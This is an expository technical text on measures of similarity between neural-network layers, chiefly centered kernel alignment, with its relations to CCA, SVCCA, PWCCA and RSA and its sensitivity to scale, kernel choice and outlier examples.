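The inner product is only one way to say how similar two examples are. A *kernel* is any similarity function k that behaves like an inner product, possibly in some other space with far more dimensions. Applying it to all pairs of examples gives a kernel matrix K for the first layer and L for the second. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which Gretton and colleagues proposed in 2005 as a test of whether two sets of variables are independent, extends the inner product above to any such pair:

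$$\text{HSIC}(K,L)=\frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\operatorname{tr}(KHLH),\qquad H=I-\tfrac1n\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top$$

The matrix H does the centering. Multiplying a kernel matrix by H on both sides makes every row and every column add up to zero, which has the same effect as centering the features from which the kernel was computed. With the plain inner product as the kernel, HSIC is the sum of the squared covariances between units, here 80/9, or about 8.9. CKA is the normalised version:

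$$\text{CKA}(K,L)=\frac{\text{HSIC}(K,L)}{\text{HSIC}(K,K)^{1/2}\;\text{HSIC}(L,L)^{1/2}}$$

The normalisation makes CKA much better than HSIC at matching layers between networks. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten small image classifiers of the same design from different random starts. For each layer of one network, they found the most similar layer in another and checked whether it was in the same position. It was 99.3 percent of the time with linear CKA, but only 22.2 percent with HSIC without the normalisation, because a layer with large activations can get a high HSIC value with almost any other layer.

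### Why rotation and scale drop out

The proof takes one line for a rotation Q and one for a positive scale factor α:

$$(XQ)(XQ)^\top = XQQ^\top X^\top = XX^\top$$

$$\frac{\langle \alpha^2 XX^\top,\,YY^\top\rangle}{\|\alpha^2 XX^\top\|\,\|YY^\top\|}=\frac{\langle XX^\top,\,YY^\top\rangle}{\|XX^\top\|\,\|YY^\top\|}$$

Rotating X leaves its Gram matrix unchanged. Scaling X by α multiplies the Gram matrix by α², which cancels in the normalization. The same holds for Y, which can have a different rotation and scale factor.

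The argument fails for a stretch along one axis. If A is such a stretch, the Gram matrix becomes XAAᵀXᵀ, and AAᵀ isn't the identity. This is why Y scores 0.86 against X even though we can turn either into the other without losing information. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which ignores stretches, would give this pair a score of 1.

### A few large components can decide the score

How much does a stretch matter? That depends on how much the examples vary along the stretched direction, as we can see by splitting each layer into principal components. The first principal component is the direction along which the examples vary most, the second is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to it, and so on. Let λᵢ be n − 1 times the variance along component i, and let uᵢ be the list of the examples' positions on that component, rescaled to length 1. The Gram matrix is then a weighted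 sum:

$$XX^\top=\sum_i \lambda^X_i\,u^X_i (u^X_i)^\top$$

The inner product of one such term from X and one from Y is the squared inner product of their two lists, which is the squared correlation between the two components. Inserting both sums into CKA gives

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_j \lambda^X_i\lambda^Y_j\,\langle u^X_i,u^Y_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\lambda^X_i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j(\lambda^Y_j)^2}}.$$

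In the example, X has λ values of 8 and 2, and Y has 8 and 8. The components of the two layers coincide, so the numerator is 8 × 8 + 2 × 8 = 80.

CKA weights each pair of components, one from each layer, by the product of their variances. Suppose two layers share one component with a variance of 100, and each also has 50 components with a variance of 1 that are unrelated to the other layer. A third of each layer's variance then has no counterpart in the other, but CKA is 10,000/10,050, or 0.995. If instead the 50 small components match perfectly and the large ones are unrelated, CKA is 0.005.

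Whether this weighting is a defect depends on whether the large components matter most. Kornblith and colleagues found that the Gram matrices of two trained classifiers had similar effects mainly on the large components. In the second-to-last layer, which had 64 units, the shared part had about 10 dimensions, matching the number of image categories. When they computed CKA within each category and averaged the results, the value was about the same as over all images, which suggests that CKA measures more than how the categories are separated.

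Because of this weighting, the score also depends on how a network stores a feature. Suppose a layer contains one copy of X's unit 1 and four copies of its unit 2. Its Gram matrix is the same as Y's, so it scores 0.86 against X even though it contains no new feature. More generally, Yamins and Nayebi point out that rescaling and duplicating features reweight the score, and they prove that even an exact linear match between two networks doesn't guarantee a high linear CKA. For instance, suppose two copies of a network have a layer with two uncorrelated units of equal variance, and the first unit is made ten times larger in one copy and the second ten times larger in the other. If the later weights compensate, as they can with ReLU, the networks still compute the same function, but the score for this layer is 0.02.

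Noise can have a similar effect. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives an upper limit on linear CKA for two representations that are identical except that one also contains strong noise in many dimensions. If the original representation occupies k dimensions and there are P examples, linear CKA is at most about √(k/P), or 0.1 for 10 dimensions and 1,000 examples.

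### Choosing a kernel

Linear CKA, the version that uses the plain inner product, detects only linear relations between units. For example, one layer might have a single unit with values −1, 0 and 1 on three inputs, and another layer a single unit with the squares of those values, 1, 0 and 1. The first unit determines the second, but their covariance is zero, so linear CKA is also zero.

The usual alternative is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, also called the Gaussian kernel:

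$$k(x_i,x_j)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x_i-x_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The similarity given by an RBF kernel equals 1 for identical examples and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Since it depends only on distances, a rotation still has no effect. The *bandwidth* σ sets how quickly the similarity falls. Kornblith and colleagues choose σ as a fraction of the median distance between examples, so that scaling the whole layer also scales σ and leaves the score unchanged. With σ at half the median, the similarity is 0.88 for two examples at a quarter of the median distance, 0.14 at the median distance, and 0.0003 at twice the median. A small bandwidth makes the score depend on which examples are close neighbours and treats all distant pairs nearly alike. In the example with the squares, an RBF kernel with σ equal to the median distance gives a score of 0.26 instead of 0.

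RBF CKA approaches linear CKA as the bandwidth σ grows. When σ is large, the RBF kernel's value for two examples is close to 1 − d²/(2σ²), where d is the distance between them. Centering removes the 1, and centering the table of −d²/2 values gives the same matrix as centering the linear Gram matrix. *Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space* (Alvarez, 2026) shows that the gap between the two scores shrinks at least as fast as (ρ/σ)², where ρ is the largest distance between two examples divided by the median distance, and σ is also in units of the median distance. Since ρ is at least 1, the bandwidths that Kornblith and colleagues used, 0.2 to 0.8, are too small for this result to guarantee agreement with linear CKA.

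In their convolutional networks, the choice of kernel hardly mattered except at the smallest bandwidth. The RBF kernel found the right layer in 80.6 percent of cases at a bandwidth of 0.2, 99.1 percent at 0.4 and 99.3 percent at 0.8, the same as linear CKA. The choice mattered more in small transformers trained to translate from English to German. On activations taken after each addition to the residual stream, linear CKA found the right sublayer in 73.6 percent of cases, while the RBF kernel did so in 98.1 percent at a bandwidth of 0.4 but only 76.2 percent at 0.2. A few very large components in the stream might explain why linear CKA did poorly. A paper that reports RBF CKA without the bandwidth omits a setting that can change the result.

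### Where the measure came from

Statisticians know linear CKA as the RV coefficient, which Robert and Escoufier introduced in 1976 to extend the squared correlation from two variables to two sets of variables. The term "alignment" comes from research on kernel methods, where the user has to choose a kernel before training a classifier. In the early 2000s, Cristianini and colleagues proposed comparing each candidate's kernel matrix with an ideal one built from the correct labels, without centering either matrix, and preferring the kernel that aligned best.

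Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment*, added the centering step and showed that it matters. In their example, all points of one class are at (−1, 0) and all points of the other are at (1, 0), so a vertical line separates them. With equally large classes and a kernel that adds 1 to the inner product, the kernel's alignment with the labels is 0.71 without centering and 1 with it.

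They also measured how well alignment predicted the accuracy of various kernels on five data sets. On the splice data set, accuracy had a correlation of 0.95 with centered alignment and −0.45 with uncentered alignment, so choosing kernels by uncentered alignment would have favoured the worse ones. On a second data set the correlations were 0.96 with centering and 0.86 without, and on the other three they differed by less than 0.02. In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues adopted the centered formula and replaced the labels with the kernel matrix of a second network.

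### The link to representational similarity analysis

Neuroscientists compare tables of distances between stimuli, a method called representational similarity analysis (RSA). Williams (2025) proves in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* that RSA and centered kernel alignment give the same score once RSA includes a centering step.

The reason is short. The squared distance between two examples follows from the kernel matrix:

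$$D_{ij}=K_{ii}+K_{jj}-2K_{ij}$$

K_ii is constant across each row of the table, and K_jj is constant down each column. Centering subtracts row and column averages, so both terms vanish, and the centered distance table is −2 times the centered kernel matrix. The factor −2 appears in both networks' tables and cancels in the cosine. Linear CKA is therefore RSA that uses squared straight-line distances, centers the distance tables and compares them with a cosine. With an RBF kernel, the corresponding distances level off for pairs that are far apart. This closely resembles topological RSA, a recent variant.

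Without centering, the lowest possible RSA score is higher. Suppose one layer has a single unit with the values 1, −1 and 0 on three stimuli, and another has a single unit with the values 1, 1 and −2. The units are uncorrelated, so linear CKA is 0. The squared distances are 4, 1 and 1 in the first layer and 0, 9 and 9 in the second, and the cosine between these lists is 1/3. Williams points out that the uncentered score cannot fall below 1/3 for any arrangement of three points in the plane. He leaves open whether centering is always desirable.

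Much published RSA doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. As *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) notes, the original proposal was to compare the tables by Spearman correlation, which uses only the rank order of the entries. Ordinary correlation doesn't meet the conditions either, because it subtracts a single overall average instead of one for each row and column. The results can still be close. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) compared brain regions with both methods, and the scores had a correlation of 0.91 across regions. But CKA gave higher values in one part of the higher visual cortex and lower values in the early visual areas, which the study attributes to CKA's sensitivity to a few dominant components.

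### Reading a heatmap of layers

Papers usually show CKA scores as a grid of colours. Each row is a layer of one network, each column is a layer of another (or of the same one), and the colour of each cell represents the score for that pair of layers. If both axes show the same network, the diagonal is 1 by definition, so only the other cells are informative.

For two training runs of the same design, the brightest cell in each row should lie on the diagonal, which is the layer-matching test described above. For networks of different depths, the bright cells should form a line with a different slope. Kornblith and colleagues saw this pattern when they compared shallower and deeper networks, as if the extra layers had been inserted between the existing ones.

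A bright square on a heatmap of CKA scores between layers means that a run of consecutive layers has nearly the same representation. One appeared in an image classifier that was deepened by repeating its layers. Doubling the depth raised accuracy from 93.9 to 94.8 percent, but at eight times the depth accuracy fell to 91.3 percent, and more than half of the layers closely resembled the last one. The accuracy of a linear classifier trained on each layer's activations stopped improving less than halfway through the network, which suggests that the later layers contributed little. This check is worth copying because a bright square could also come from one large component that persists while smaller ones change.

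Some patterns in a heatmap reflect where the researcher took the activations. In a residual network with 62 layers, the heatmap looked like a grid because activations taken after each addition to the running sum resembled one another but not those from inside the blocks. Plotting the two kinds separately removed the grid and left a simpler pattern, with higher scores between layers that work at the same image resolution.

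### What a score of 0.8 does not mean

A CKA score of 0.8 does not mean that 80 percent of the units have a counterpart or that the layers share 80 percent of their information. X and Y in the worked example score 0.86 even though they share all their information. The two layers that each have 50 unrelated components score 0.995.

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, interpret the score as a measure of how well linear readouts from the two layers agree. Suppose we assign a random target number to each input and fit a linear readout to these targets from each layer, with a penalty on large weights. We then take the inner product of the two readouts' outputs and average it over many random sets of targets. We also compute the same average for each layer paired with itself. The first average, divided by the square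 root of the product of the other two, is exactly linear CKA. A score of 0.8 therefore describes average agreement over random tasks. For a particular task, such as telling cats from dogs, the readouts may agree much better or hardly at all, especially if the task depends on a small component.

A high score also does not show that two networks compute their answers in the same way. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) stresses that neither CKA nor RSA was meant to establish that two systems have the same mechanism. It is just as unsafe to infer from a low score that the mechanisms differ. Harvey and colleagues cite recurrent networks of different architectures that solved a task with similar dynamics but had different representational geometry.

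There is also no fixed value above which two layers count as similar. The score depends on the inputs and the kernel. It also depends on the number of examples, because no unbiased estimator of CKA exists, as *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) proves. A score of 0.8 therefore needs to be compared with scores computed under the same conditions, such as those for an untrained network or for other layers in the heatmap. If the neighbouring cells are at 0.95, for example, 0.8 is a low score.

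## What should a similarity measure ignore?

In the worked example, the layers X and Y differ only in the scale of their second unit. CKA scores their similarity at 0.86, while canonical correlation analysis (CCA) scores it at 1. CKA arose from a dispute over which of these scores is better.

The argument for a score of 1 is that the next layer's weights can absorb the inverse of any invertible linear transformation, just as they can for rotations. If we double unit 2 to get from X to Y, for example, the next layer only has to halve its weights on that unit. A measure that separates X from Y therefore detects a difference that need not matter to the network. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, gave this as a reason to use CCA, which ignores every invertible linear transformation and any constant offset.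 Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, gave a more practical reason, which is that CCA can compare layers from different architectures even though they have no natural alignment.

### Computing CCA

CCA finds weights for X's units and for Y's units that maximize the correlation between the two weighted sums over the inputs. It then finds the next most correlated pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first pair, and continues until the narrower layer has no directions left. These correlations ρ₁, ρ₂, … are the *canonical correlations*, and the score is usually their mean or the mean of their squares.

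There is a shortcut for the squared version. Center both layers, and let uᵢ again be the examples' positions on principal component i, rescaled to length 1. If the narrower layer has p units, none of them redundant, then

$$\frac{1}{p}\sum_i \rho_i^2=\frac{1}{p}\sum_i\sum_j\langle u^X_i,u^Y_j\rangle^2.$$

For X, the two lists are (0.71, −0.71, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.71, −0.71). Y has the same two lists, because rescaling them to length 1 removes the factor of 2. Each matching pair contributes 1 and each mixed pair contributes 0, so the score is 2/2 = 1.

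The double sum also appears in the formula for linear CKA, where each term is multiplied by the variances of its two components. Kornblith and colleagues point out that linear CKA therefore resembles CCA weighted by variance. Because of this weighting, the two measures can rank pairs of layers in opposite orders. If two layers share one component with a variance of 100 and each have 50 unrelated components with a variance of 1, CKA is 0.995, but the mean squared CCA correlation is 1/51, or 0.02. If only the 50 small components match, CKA is 0.005 and the mean squared correlation is 0.98.

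### Two ways to discount noise

Weighting all of a layer's directions equally is a problem if many of them are noise, and the proponents of CCA knew this. Raghu and colleagues describe a layer with 50 dimensions and two wider layers that each contain the same 50 dimensions plus 150 others, which are noise in one wider layer and useful in the other. CCA gives 50 perfect correlations when the small layer is compared with either wider layer, so it does not distinguish the two cases.

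Their method, singular vector CCA (SVCCA), first reduces each layer to the principal components that together explain 99 percent of its variance, then applies CCA to those components and averages the correlations. They also showed that an image classifier could use only the 25 leading SVCCA directions of a 512-unit fully connected layer and remain nearly as accurate, without retraining.

But the first step makes scale matter again. If we shrink X's second unit by a factor of ten, the first unit accounts for 99.8 percent of the variance and SVCCA discards the second. When we compare each version with a layer whose only unit separates C from D, the original X scores 1 and the shrunken version scores 0, although an invertible transformation connects them. SVCCA ignores such a transformation only if the first step keeps the same components.

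Morcos and colleagues kept all the directions and weighted them instead. They had noticed that many canonical correlations between a layer during training and the same layer at the end kept changing long after accuracy had levelled off, and they took the unsettled directions to be noise. In their projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), hᵢ is the i-th canonical weighted sum for the first layer, rescaled to length 1, and xⱼ is that layer's unit j:

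$$\text{PWCCA}=\frac{\sum_i \alpha_i\rho_i}{\sum_i\alpha_i},\qquad \alpha_i=\sum_j|\langle h_i,x_j\rangle|$$

For example, suppose a layer V has the same first unit as X and a second unit with values 1, 1, −1 and −1, which correlates with neither unit of X. The canonical correlations are 1 and 0, so plain CCA gives a mean of 0.5. With X as the first layer, the α values are 2.83 and 1.41, and PWCCA is 0.67. With V as the first layer, the α values are 2.83 and 2, and PWCCA is 0.59. The score depends on which layer comes first because the weights come only from that layer.

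Morcos and colleagues used PWCCA to compare image classifiers trained on correct labels with classifiers that had to memorise random ones. In the later layers, the networks trained on correct labels resembled one another more than the memorising networks did. Euclidean and cosine distances between the layers did not show this because, they argue, each network had learned a different linear transformation of a similar solution. That is a good reason not to compare raw coordinates. But those distances would also have failed if the networks had differed only by rotations, so the result doesn't show that a measure should ignore stretches too.

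### Kornblith and colleagues' objections

Kornblith and colleagues agreed that the next layer can undo an invertible transformation, but they gave three reasons why a similarity measure should not ignore all such transformations. One is a theorem about representations X and Y that each have n examples and p units, where p is at least n. If both have rank n, meaning that no example's row is a linear combination of the other rows, then every measure that ignores invertible linear transformations gives X and Y the same score against any third representation.

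An example with two inputs and two units shows why. If the cat is at (1, 0) and the dog is at (0, 1), multiplying by a matrix with the rows (3, 1) and (2, 5) moves the cat to (3, 1) and the dog to (2, 5). A different invertible matrix could move them to any other pair of points, as long as neither point is a multiple of the other. The general proof adds p − n rows to X and to Y so that both become invertible square matrices X′ and Y′. The matrix A = X′⁻¹Y′ then turns X′ into Y′, and therefore X into Y. A measure that ignores multiplication by A cannot distinguish a trained layer from a table of random numbers of the same size. The theorem does not apply to measures that ignore only rotations, because a rotation preserves distances and so cannot move the points to arbitrary positions.

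Some layers are this wide. A convolutional layer with 96 channels at each of 32 × 32 image positions has 98,304 units, while CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. But the theorem doesn't apply when there are far more examples than units, so it limits where one can use CCA without refuting the argument behind CCA.

Mutual information, which measures how much one set of variables reveals about another, ignores even more, since it is unchanged by any invertible transformation, linear or not. Kornblith and colleagues note that in a network whose layers are all invertible, every pair of layers has the same mutual information, so it cannot be used to identify which layers correspond.

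Their second reason is that gradient descent depends on scale. Suppose we train a linear readout on X with steps of size η. Each step multiplies the error along component i by 1 − ηλᵢ, where λᵢ is the component's sum of squares. X has λ values of 8 and 2. With η = 0.1, five steps leave 0.03 percent of the error along the first component but 33 percent along the second. Y has λ values of 8 and 8, so the same five steps leave 0.03 percent along both. X and Y contain the same information, but a readout learns to separate C from D much faster when trained on Y. Rotating the activations has no such effect on gradient descent, provided the starting weights come from a distribution without preferred directions.

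This reason is weaker than it looks. It concerns how a layer would learn, while most comparisons concern networks that have finished learning. It also implies that a measure for networks trained with Adam shouldn't ignore rotations either, because rotations change Adam's steps.

Their third reason is empirical and harder to dismiss. Separately trained networks tend to agree on which components are large.

 

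Kornblith and colleagues coloured each CIFAR-10 test image by its position on the two largest components of one network, then plotted the images on the two largest components of another. The colours formed an orderly pattern, which we would have no reason to expect if the scale of a component were an accident of training. Distances between examples depend mainly on the large components, and other researchers had already used such distances, for instance to transfer the style of one picture to another. CCA discards the scale of the components, so it gives the same score to two networks that match only in a large component as to two that match only in a small one.

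### The layer-matching test

Kornblith and colleagues supported their argument with the test described earlier, which checks whether a measure can match each layer to its counterpart in a network with a different random start. They ran it on ten image classifiers with ten layers each and ten translation transformers with twelve sublayers each. For the transformers, they took activations at four places in every sublayer, so the table gives a range. Linear regression here means the share of one layer's variance explained by the best linear prediction from the other layer.

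| Measure | Image classifiers, % correct | Transformers, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4 | 85.3–94.9 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6 | 87.8–95.3 |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9 | 75.9–89.5 |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1 | 84.7–90.8 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 87.0–96.1 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 36.9–83.7 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 73.6–95.6 |

The test on the image classifiers left out the final layer, so random guessing among the other nine would be right about 11 percent of the time. The CCA measures did little better, and no cut-off for SVCCA revealed the order of the layers. On the transformers, every measure did far better than chance. Averaged over the four places, squared CCA (91.5 percent) did better than linear CKA (83.5 percent).

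CCA's failure on the image classifiers is more likely due to the number of units than to ignoring stretches alone, which should have made it fail on the transformers too. The image classifiers' first layers had 16 channels at 32 × 32 positions, or 16,384 units, and a layer that wide can partly reproduce almost any pattern across 50,000 images. The transformers' layers all had the same width, and the 75,804 word fragments far outnumbered their units. The test is therefore strong evidence against using CCA on wide convolutional layers, but only weak evidence about which transformations a measure should ignore.

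The test also relies on the assumption that layers at the same depth do the same job in every training run. This is plausible for networks of the same design, but it is part of what researchers want to find out. Because the test uses only the ranking of the scores, a measure can pass even if its values mean little in themselves. Ding and colleagues later tested PWCCA and CKA scores against differences in how networks behave.

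In the transformers, attention and feed-forward sublayers scale their features differently, and this difference recurs across training runs. It appears as a checkerboard in the CKA heatmap. CCA misses it because CCA scores are identical before and after the scaling step.

### The function does not fix the scale either

CKA's choice can be criticized in the same way. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, showed that the reorderings and positive rescalings described earlier are the only linear transformations that can pass through a layer's ReLU function. Unlike CKA, a measure designed to ignore only what leaves a ReLU network's function unchanged would ignore separate rescalings of individual coordinates and detect rotations.

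Godfrey and colleagues tested this on a small image classifier. They transformed one layer just before its ReLU, froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest. Random reorderings and rescalings reduced accuracy much less than random rotations did. They also built versions of CKA and Procrustes distance (explained below) that ignore only reorderings and positive rescalings. Their CKA kernel multiplies two examples coordinate by coordinate and takes the largest product, whereas linear CKA takes the sum. But when they connected the early layers of one trained network to the late layers of another, a general linear map between them preserved accuracy better than reordering and rescaling alone. Separately trained networks evidently differ by more than their exact symmetries, which is a practical reason to ignore rotations even in ReLU layers.

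Standardising every unit before computing CKA would raise the score between X and Y to 1, but it would lower the score between X and its copy rotated by 45 degrees from 1 to 0.86. The two units of the rotated copy already have equal variance, so standardising them does not undo the mixing. A measure that ignores both rotations and separate rescalings of units must ignore every invertible linear change, because any such change is a rotation followed by a stretch along the axes and another rotation.

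When the scale of individual units isn't fixed, linear CKA can come arbitrarily close to zero for networks that compute the same function, as Yamins and Nayebi prove. In the earlier example of two equivalent networks that each enlarge a different unit tenfold, linear CKA was 0.02. With a factor of 100, it falls to 0.0002.

The problem is not peculiar to CKA. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, found it in recommender systems. Such a system can give every user and every item a short list of numbers, an *embedding*, and predict the user's interest in the item from the inner product of the two. The model has the form XAB^⊤, where X records which users chose which items, the rows of XA are the user embeddings and the rows of B are the item embeddings. For any diagonal matrix D with no zeros on its diagonal,

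$$(AD)(BD^{-1})^\top = ADD^{-1}B^\top = AB^\top,$$

so the predictions stay the same if we multiply each dimension of the user embeddings by some factor and divide the same dimension of the item embeddings by it. The cosine similarities do not stay the same. Take two items at (1, 1) and (1, −1) and a user at (3, 2):

| | User | Item 1 | Item 2 | Predictions | Cosine between items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
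| Original | (3, 2) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 5 and 1 | 0 |
| D = diag(1, 10) | (3, 20) | (1, 0.1) | (1, −0.1) | 5 and 1 | 0.98 |
| D = diag(10, 1) | (30, 2) | (0.1, 1) | (0.1, −1) | 5 and 1 | −0.98 |

Rescaling the dimensions of a model's item embeddings can make the same two items look unrelated, nearly identical or nearly opposite under cosine similarity, without changing any prediction. Steck and colleagues show that when a model has as many dimensions as items, one such rescaling gives every pair of different items a cosine of exactly 0. Rescaling the dimensions also changes linear CKA, because it too starts from inner products between rows of the representation matrix.

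The penalty on large weights determines whether this freedom survives training. Penalizing only the product AB^⊤ leaves D free, while penalizing the user and item embeddings separately makes the solution unique up to a rotation, which doesn't affect cosines. Steck and colleagues leave open whether this unique solution gives the most meaningful similarities. Their proofs cover only linear models, but they expect similar or larger problems in deep networks. As remedies, they suggest training on cosine similarity from the start, or computing it after mapping the embeddings back to the original data space.

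Deep networks are often trained with weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squares of all weights. Suppose a ReLU unit's incoming weight vector has length 4 and its outgoing weight vector has length 1, giving a penalty of 16 + 1 = 17. Halving the incoming weights and doubling the outgoing ones preserves the function and lowers the penalty to 4 + 4 = 8. Weight decay thus pushes each unit towards a particular scale. This supports Kornblith and colleagues' view that scale in trained networks is not arbitrary, but the scale depends on the training recipe, so two networks trained with different recipes could compute the same function and still get a low CKA score.

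### Matching the measure to the question

Klabunde and colleagues recommend that a similarity measure ignore exactly those transformations that one considers to leave representations equivalent. These can differ between applications. For example, if the axes of a word embedding were built to represent scales such as "bright" to "dark", even a rotation destroys the meaning of the axes.

Harvey and colleagues turn the dispute over scale into a choice of penalty. They interpret both CKA and CCA as average agreement between linear readouts, but CKA penalizes large weights and CCA penalizes large outputs. Separating C from D takes twice the weight in X that it takes in Y, so under CKA's penalty the best readout from X carries that distinction only a quarter as strongly as the best readout from Y. Under CCA's penalty, the size of the weights doesn't matter, and the difference between X and Y disappears.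 CCA therefore suits the question of what information a layer contains, and CKA the question of what is easy to read from it.

Kornblith and colleagues describe an intermediate option, a regularised form of CCA that, suitably normalised, weights each component by λ/(λ + κ). For X and Y, the score is 1 at κ = 0, 0.97 at κ = 2, and approaches 0.86 as κ grows. The researchers considered having to choose κ a drawback for exploratory work. One could choose it by cross-validation, but that takes a lot of computation, and the sample size would bias the result.

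The table below runs from measures that ignore little more than the order of the units to CCA, which ignores every invertible linear map. *Procrustes distance* is the distance left between two sets of points after rotating one to fit the other as closely as possible. For X and Y, it is 1.41. One-to-one matching distance uses reorderings of the units instead of rotations, and soft matching distance extends it to layers of different widths. Reordering the units cannot change PWCCA, because its weights are sums over all units, although Klabunde and colleagues list it as sensitive even to reordering. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* notes that similarity measures often disagree in practice, which is unsurprising given how much they differ.

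| Measure | Reordering units | Rescaling each unit by a positive factor | Rotation | Scaling the whole layer | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one matching distance | ignores | registers | registers | registers | registers |
| Soft matching distance | ignores | registers | registers | ignores | registers |
| Correlation matching of units | ignores | ignores | registers | ignores | registers |
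| Godfrey and colleagues' ReLU versions of CKA and Procrustes | ignores | ignores | registers | ignores | registers |
| PWCCA | ignores | ignores in second layer only | ignores in second layer only | ignores | ignores in second layer only |
| Procrustes distance | ignores | registers | ignores | registers | registers |
| Linear CKA, and RBF CKA with a median-based bandwidth | ignores | registers | ignores | ignores | registers |
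| SVCCA | ignores | ignores if the same components survive | ignores | ignores | ignores if the same components survive |
| Linear regression | ignores | ignores in predicting layer only | ignores | ignores | ignores in predicting layer only |
| CCA | ignores | ignores | ignores | ignores | ignores |

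## When does CKA mislead even with plenty of data?

CKA can be close to zero for two layers that agree on all but a few examples, if one of the layers represents those few very differently from the rest. Collecting more data does not reliably help, because even a single example can have this effect.

### Moving some of the examples

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out what happens when part of a layer's examples move together. Take a centered layer X and make a copy in which a share ρ of the examples, the set S, stay where they are while all the others move a distance c in the same direction. As c grows, linear CKA between the layer and its copy approaches a fixed value:

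$$\lim_{c\to\infty}\text{CKA}(X,X_c)=\Gamma(\rho)\,\frac{\|\bar x_S\|^2}{\frac1n\sum_i\|x_i\|^2}\,\sqrt{d_{\text{eff}}},\qquad \Gamma(\rho)=\frac{\rho}{1-\rho},\qquad d_{\text{eff}}=\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

Γ(ρ) depends only on how the examples are divided. It is 1 for equal halves and about 0.0001 if S contains one example in 10,000. The fraction is the squared length of the mean of S divided by the average squared length of all examples, so it is large when the examples in S lie close together and far from the overall average. The last factor uses the *effective dimension* of X, computed from the λ values of its principal components. The effective dimension is 10 for ten components of equal variance and close to 1 when one component dominates.

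The direction of the shift does not appear in the formula. It also does not matter which group moves, because moving one group forward differs from moving the other back only by an offset shared by all the points, which centering removes.

When c is large, the shift dominates everything else in the copy, so the copy behaves like a layer with a single unit that indicates whether an example has moved. The limit is the CKA between X and that unit, which is low unless the division into moved and unmoved examples already accounted for most of the variance in X.

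Layer X from the worked example has an effective dimension of 1.47 and an average squared length of 2.5. Moving input C from (0, 1) to (0, 11) lowers the CKA between X and its copy from 1 to 0.26. As C moves further out, the score approaches 1/3 × 1/2.5 × √1.47, or 0.16. For input A, which starts further from the centre, the limit is 0.65.

With many examples, the limit when a single example moves is far lower. Suppose a layer has 10,000 examples and an effective dimension of 25, and the example that moves has a typical length, so the fraction is 1. The limit is then 0.0001 × 1 × 5 = 0.0005, even though the other 9,999 examples are identical in both layers.

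However, the example has to move a long way to lower CKA substantially. If it moves at right angles to the directions the layer already uses, CKA is still about 0.7 when the example is 45 times as far from the centre as a typical one, and about 0.2 at 100 times.

### Experiments with shifted groups

Davari and colleagues first tested this on artificial data. They drew 10,000 points from a 1,000-dimensional cube and another 10,000 from a second cube next to it, then moved the second cube away in a random direction. The distances within each cube did not change, but linear CKA between the original and shifted data soon fell below 0.2. For this arrangement, the formula gives a limit of about 0.11.

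CKA with an RBF kernel also fell when the bandwidth was the median distance between examples or half of it. It did not change when the bandwidth was 0.2 times the median, but Davari and colleagues point out that such a narrow kernel captures only very local and possibly trivial relations. At that bandwidth, two examples separated by the median distance have a similarity of 0.000004, and nearly all pairs of points in a 1,000-dimensional cube are about the median distance apart.

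For a more realistic test, they took the activations of 10,000 training images in the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier. They found the planes that best separate the image categories, which sorted about 91 percent of the images correctly, and shifted one category at a time in a direction that crossed none of these planes. The shift therefore left the linear classifier's accuracy unchanged, but CKA between the original and shifted activations quickly dropped to about 0. Shifting a single image also lowered CKA, but the image had to move much farther.

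Such a shift may not affect the rest of the network. If the next layer's weight vectors are at right angles to the shift, the weighted sums stay the same.

CKA can also miss a difference between representations when groups of examples lie far apart. In *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026) describe two distant clusters and swap the positions of some examples within one of them. CKA between the representations before and after the swap approaches 1 as the distance between the clusters grows, even though the swap has destroyed the arrangement inside that cluster.

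### Blocks of similar layers

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, found that outliers this extreme do occur in ordinary networks. They were trying to explain their own result from 2021, when they had computed CKA between all the layers of image classifiers of various widths and depths. In the largest networks, the heatmaps contained bright squares, or blocks, that spanned many consecutive layers. The blocks appeared when a network was large relative to its training set, on both medical images and photographs. One possible interpretation was that the layers in a block were redundant.

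All layers in a block shared a first principal component that accounted for most of their variance, which suggested that the component reflected something in the data. But it was very different in networks that differed only in their random initialization.

Nguyen and colleagues measured each test image's value along the shared component. Most images had small values, but a few had values orders of magnitude larger than the median. These dominant images all had blue backgrounds in one 164-layer network and white backgrounds in another network of the same design. A plain blue picture activated the first network even more strongly than the blue photographs did, while a plain white one had much less effect. In the second network, the effects of blue and white were reversed.

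The researchers then left out the 10 percent of images with the largest values and computed CKA again on the same networks. The blocks disappeared in all three training runs they examined, and in one run leaving out 1 percent was enough. The blocks therefore reflected a large response to a few images that the layers passed on, and gave little information about how those layers handled the rest. Other kernels were also sensitive to the dominant images, but linear CKA produced the strongest blocks.

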